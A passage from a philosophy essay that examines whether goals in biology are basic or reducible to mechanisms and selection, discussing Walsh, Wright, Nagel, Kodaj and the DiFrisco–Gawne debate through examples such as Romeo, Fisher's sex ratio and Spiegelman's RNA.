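Walsh accepts that physical causes are enough to produce every movement Romeo makes. Romeo's nerves and muscles explain how he got over the wall, and his goal explains why he climbed it instead of doing something else. Nahas and Sachs describe these as answers to different questions, each complete without the other.

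It is less clear that the second kind of explanation isn't causal. To give Romeo a different goal, an experimenter would have to change something about him, for instance by telling him that Tybalt has insulted his family. Walsh borrows from a view of causation on which one thing causes another if changing the first reliably changes the second. On that view, Romeo's *having* the goal causes him to climb. Walsh could answer that the explanation cites the goal itself, being with Juliet, rather than Romeo's having it. But being with Juliet explains the climb only because Romeo already has it as a goal.

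Mistakes also show how much the explanation of Romeo's behavior depends on his present state. Suppose Romeo climbs the wall, not knowing that Juliet has left for Friar Laurence's cell. Climbing isn't required to reach her and won't help. Fulda claims only that a system *typically* does what its goal requires, so one mistake doesn't refute the account. But to explain the mistake, we have to mention where Romeo thought Juliet was.

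### Two readings of Wright's formula

Wright proposed a formula for goal-directed behaviour as well as one for functions. Under this formula, behaviour is directed at a goal if it tends to bring about the goal and occurs *because* it tends to do so. The second condition excludes lucky accidents. If a gust of wind blew Romeo over the wall, it would bring him to Juliet, but the wind would not have blown because it tended to bring him to her.

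Nahas finds two ways to read "because". On one reading, the consequences of behaviour explain it by being among its causes. Natural selection can make this true, since earlier animals survived by behaving in the same way. Self-maintenance can too, since an organism's activity maintains the parts that carry it out. This reading lets us explain goals in ordinary causal terms, but it needs to be restricted to exclude the stick held against a rock by its own backwash.

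On the other reading, goals explain behaviour as goals, not as a special kind of cause. Nahas finds support for this in Wright's own papers, where he denied that statements about goals can be translated into causal ones and rejected Nagel's claim that the two differ in emphasis. Wright called explanations by goals "etiological", which sounds causal, but he may have meant the word as broadly as Aristotle meant *aitia*, which covers anything that answers the question why. If so, Wright's formula for goals doesn't commit him to a historical account of them, even though his formula for functions inspired the best-known historical account.

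A third possibility is that Romeo climbs because he can tell, from what he sees now, that climbing leads to Juliet. If he saw broken glass on top of the wall, he would look for another way. His behaviour would then depend, through ordinary causes, on what it would bring about, so this explanation requires neither a history of selection nor taking goals as basic. Kenton and colleagues use a similar test for agents, asking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

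On the third reading, Wright's formula fits Romeo but not the frogs whose eyes Sperry rotated, which never learned to correct their strikes. To say that an ordinary frog strikes upwards *because* that tends to catch flies, we would have to appeal to its ancestors. Wright's formula may therefore require a history for rigid behaviour but not for flexible behaviour. Nagel's account avoids this split, since it covers both the frog and Romeo.

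### The case for taking goals as basic

One argument for taking goals as basic is that people can observe them. Wright thought it obvious when a rabbit is fleeing, or when a squirrel gathering twigs is building a nest. Observers agree about such cases as reliably as they do about much else they see.

People can agree that something has a goal and be wrong. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Nearly all the students described characters fighting and chasing one another. But the shapes weren't chasing anything. If an animator had moved the circle elsewhere, the triangle wouldn't have followed. So an impression of purpose is a reason to test for a goal, but it can't replace the test. Even a correct impression doesn't show that goals are basic, just as recognizing water doesn't show that water is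 an element.

A second argument is that goals let us predict behavior. Someone who knows that Romeo wants to see Juliet can predict that he will get past the wall, without knowing about the molecules in his brain. The same explanation also covers systems that work very differently. Fulda compares a cheetah hunting a gazelle with an amoeba hunting smaller single-celled creatures and a white blood cell pursuing bacteria. The cheetah runs and the amoeba oozes, but both change direction when their prey does. Describing only the cheetah's muscles and the amoeba's chemistry would miss what the chases have in common.

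That is a good reason to have a general description of pursuit, but it doesn't need the word "goal". We can say that each pursuer adjusts its course, over a range of conditions, in a way that tends to close the distance to its prey. A homing missile does the same. Nagel meant his account to provide this kind of description, so a reductionist doesn't have to describe every chase molecule by molecule.

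The third argument is an analogy with viscosity. An engineer can measure how thick a syrup is and predict how fast it will flow through a pipe, using only large-scale properties such as pressure and the pipe's width. Fulda argues that physicists accept viscosity as real because they need it to explain how fluids behave, and that they don't define it in terms of molecules. Biologists might accept goals on the same grounds.

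But physicists have derived viscosity from the motion of molecules, at least for gases. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell worked out from molecular collisions that a gas should be equally viscous over a wide range of densities. This surprised him, and experiments later confirmed it. Viscosity is a good example of a concept that scientists could rely on before anyone had derived it. It gives no reason to think that goals can't be derived, and it suggests that we might learn something by deriving them. Nahas warns that an example from physics may have only limited application in biology.

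### Whether this assumes what needs explaining

Nahas worries that Walsh's approach assumes what it should explain, a move Bertrand Russell compared to choosing theft over honest toil. Philosophers wanted to know how goals could exist in a world of physical causes, but Walsh begins with organisms that already have them.

Fulda takes this worry seriously. He thinks a satisfactory theory must say what realizes goals in the physical world, in terms that don't mention goals, and must also show that explanations by goals are indispensable. In his view, theories based on closure of constraints do only the first, and Walsh's theory does only the second. He proposes combining them, so that goals are basic in the theory of how organisms behave, and closure of constraints describes the physical organization that makes such behaviour possible.

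This answers the charge of theft, but only by giving up the more ambitious claim. Goals would be basic in one branch of theory, as viscosity is in a plumber's calculations, but a system would still have them because of how its parts are organized. It would then be hard to see why the system's past should matter, since an accidental copy of Romeo would have the same organization and would climb for the same reason. Fulda treats the link between natural selection and functions as a separate question, which fits this conclusion.

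A stronger claim is that goals are basic in the world itself, so they don't follow from any physical organization. That would undermine the argument from accidental copies, because a body identical to Romeo's might lack his goal. But we couldn't find out whether it did, because Romeo and his copy would respond to every obstacle in the same way.

### What a basic goal would be

Such a goal is hard even to define. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, looks for a clear definition and rejects several candidates. A goal can't be a future event that causes the behaviour leading up to it, because some behaviour never reaches its goal. If Romeo falls off the wall and never meets Juliet, their meeting can't have caused him to climb.

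Kodaj also rejects the idea that every causal power is directed at a goal. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but it doesn't strive to, and it can't repel them well or badly. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain goals by the directedness of powers in general, but less of a problem for Tugby, who bases goals on powers that are plastic and persistent.

The philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan made a more precise proposal. They imagined a rock whose goal is the centre of the Earth. At each moment, the rock takes whichever available path will bring it closer to the centre fastest, for at least a short time. If there is a bucket below, the rock falls into it, because going round would mean moving sideways first.

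Kodaj replies with an imaginary Moon Stone. Every five seconds it jumps 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance to the Moon, and once it is within a kilometre it jumps the whole way. Between jumps it falls like an ordinary rock. Starting from the Earth, about 380,000 km away, it is some 380 km from the Moon after one jump, less than half a kilometre away after two, and there after three. By Hawthorne and Nolan's rule, the stone's goal is the centre of the Earth until it arrives, since it fits the rule whenever it isn't jumping, but if it has a goal at all, the goal is obviously the Moon.

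Romeo is a simpler counterexample. To reach the only gate, he may have to walk along the wall and away from Juliet for several minutes. Under Hawthorne and Nolan's rule, he would stay where he is, because standing still doesn't take him further away. The rule describes the filings pressed against the card much better than it describes Romeo. A definition that fits him has to depend on where his route leads, not just on whether each step brings him closer to Juliet.

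### Equilibrium by another name

Explanations by goals may just be equilibrium explanations, which explain an outcome by showing that the system would have reached it from many starting points. The ball in the bowl is the simplest example. The philosopher Elliott Sober's example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females.

Suppose 100 males and 300 females have 1,200 young between them. Every animal has one father and one mother, so a male has 12 young on average and a female has 4. Parents who tend to produce sons will therefore have more grandchildren. If this tendency is heritable, males will become more common until the advantage disappears. If there were too few females, daughters would have the advantage instead. We can therefore explain an equal sex ratio without knowing what the ratio used to be.

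Hardly anyone thinks the population has the goal of equal numbers of sons and daughters, yet it passes something like both of Fulda's tests. Selection favours whichever sex is scarcer, and the end point can also change. If raising a son took twice as much of parents' resources as raising a daughter, the population would settle at about two daughters for every son, and selection would favour daughters when numbers were equal. So Fulda's counterfactuals don't by themselves distinguish goals from equilibria.

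Nahas replies by comparing the ball with a mouse that runs down into a bowl to get cheese. The ball can only follow the slope, but the mouse might have ignored the cheese, and it may jump out of the bowl if frightened. An explanation that mentions the mouse's goal implies that it could have done these other things.

This is a real difference, but having alternatives can't be what makes something goal-directed. An adult male mayfly can't eat, and spends its few remaining hours looking for a mate. Its search is goal-directed even though it can do very little else. The mouse's alternatives also don't require goals to be basic. The mouse can run from danger because it has ears, nerves and legs that the ball lacks. Unlike the ball, it also uses its own energy to correct its course in response to signals, which is the condition that excluded the ball earlier. These are all differences in how the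 mouse is organized now.

### What goals require

Fulda says that goals have normative implications. If an animal has a goal, the goal *requires* certain means, and we can judge what the animal does as appropriate or inappropriate. Nahas admits that the status of these norms needs more work. He compares them with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer an animal. A low wall affords climbing to Romeo, but not to a tortoise. But Gibson said that affordances are neither objective nor subjective, or are both, so the comparison doesn't clarify the status of the norms.

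Affordances seem less mysterious than Gibson suggested. Whether Romeo can climb the wall depends on its height and on his reach and strength, a relation between him and the wall that holds whatever anyone thinks. Whether he has to climb it to reach Juliet is equally a matter of fact.

Requirements of this sort are always conditional. A poisoner who wants to kill someone needs a large enough dose, but it doesn't follow that he ought to use one. If Walsh and Fulda mean only conditional requirements when they talk about norms, a reductionist can accept them too. If they mean that a system with a goal really ought to pursue it, they face the same difficulty as Mossio and Bich, who tried to derive an "ought" from what organisms need to exist, and taking goals as basic doesn't remove it.

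### Whether selection presupposes purposive organisms

Many biologists think that natural selection makes it unnecessary to treat goals as basic. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne defend this view against Walsh and others who describe all organisms as agents. They recognize two kinds of goal-directedness. One is psychological and occurs only in some animals with complex nervous systems. The other is adaptation, which selection explains. They deny that yeast, ferns and mammals share anything else that requires the word "agency". DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used for human behaviour, and that extending it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness.

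DiFrisco and Gawne also object to Nagel's criteria. Animals and plants tend towards death from many starting points, but death isn't their goal. This is a good objection to counting any reliable tendency as a goal, but it doesn't work if the system also has to compensate for disturbances. When a doctor cures someone's pneumonia, the patient's body doesn't act to bring the illness back. Its adjustments, such as coughing and making more white blood cells, work against death.

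They also ask how anyone could know a stem cell's goal. If the cell dies without developing into a specialized cell, was dying its goal? They argue that explaining an outcome by a goal is circular unless something besides the actual outcome can reveal the goal, and they doubt that anything can without reference to selection. But an experimenter can find out how a cell would respond to changed conditions, just as moving the coin revealed what the CoinRun program was pursuing.

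Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking the shiny surface for water. DiFrisco and Gawne say that this behaviour is goal-directed only because of past selection. This could mean that selection produced the mechanism that guides the insects, which Nagel and Walsh could both accept. It could also mean that an insect with the same mechanism but no ancestors would not be aiming at anything, which is the historical account of goals. The success of evolutionary biology supports the first claim much more than the second.

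Walsh reverses the usual order of explanation by arguing that organisms' ability to pursue goals helps to explain why evolution is adaptive. *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* is his main defence of this view. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of the book, calls his account intuitive and consistent with biological research. That is fairly modest support, since a rival account may be consistent with the same research.

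Nahas describes a goat that illustrates Walsh's point. It was born without working front legs and learned to move around on its hind legs. As it grew, the bones of its hind legs, pelvis and spine developed an unusual shape, and its muscles and tendons changed to match. Without such adjustments, many new features might kill the first organisms to have them. Bodies that can adjust are more likely to survive a drastic change in one part, and if the change is heritable, selection can then act on it.

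DiFrisco and Gawne would answer that goats can adjust because their ancestors evolved the mechanisms for it. That is probably true and compatible with what Walsh says about the goat. Selection can produce bodies that adjust, and their adjustments can then affect which new features survive. The two explanations conflict only if someone claims that one leaves nothing for the other to explain.

Selection can happen without purposive organisms, though. In the 1960s the American biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks it needed. They repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, because shorter molecules were quicker to copy. The molecules differed, passed on their differences and were copied at different rates, which is all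 that selection needs. The enzyme came from living things, but the molecules didn't adjust to obstacles or pursue anything. Walsh may be right about the evolution of animals and plants, but his argument doesn't show that goals come before selection everywhere.

Researchers disagree over whether goals explain anything that mechanisms and selection can't. DiFrisco and Gawne say that feedback mechanisms, which evolved by natural selection, explain the same phenomena better, and that the idea of agency has produced no testable predictions. The science writer Philip Ball objects that their target is too broad. But in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, he agrees that it would be bold to claim that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency, and that the claim would need strong evidence. Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They think explanations by goals can be shorter than mechanical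 ones and can suggest hypotheses, but may leave out important details. This usefulness is a good reason to keep talking about goals, but it does little to show that they are basic.

The other conflict is over whether being directed at something is itself a kind of adaptation. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males that researchers keep away from females live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that we can't tell whether this behaviour is adaptive by asking if it seems good for the males, and that we have to count their offspring. They are right, but we can't learn what a particular male is pursuing at a given moment by counting offspring. To find that out, we could move the females to the other side of the enclosure and see whether he follows.
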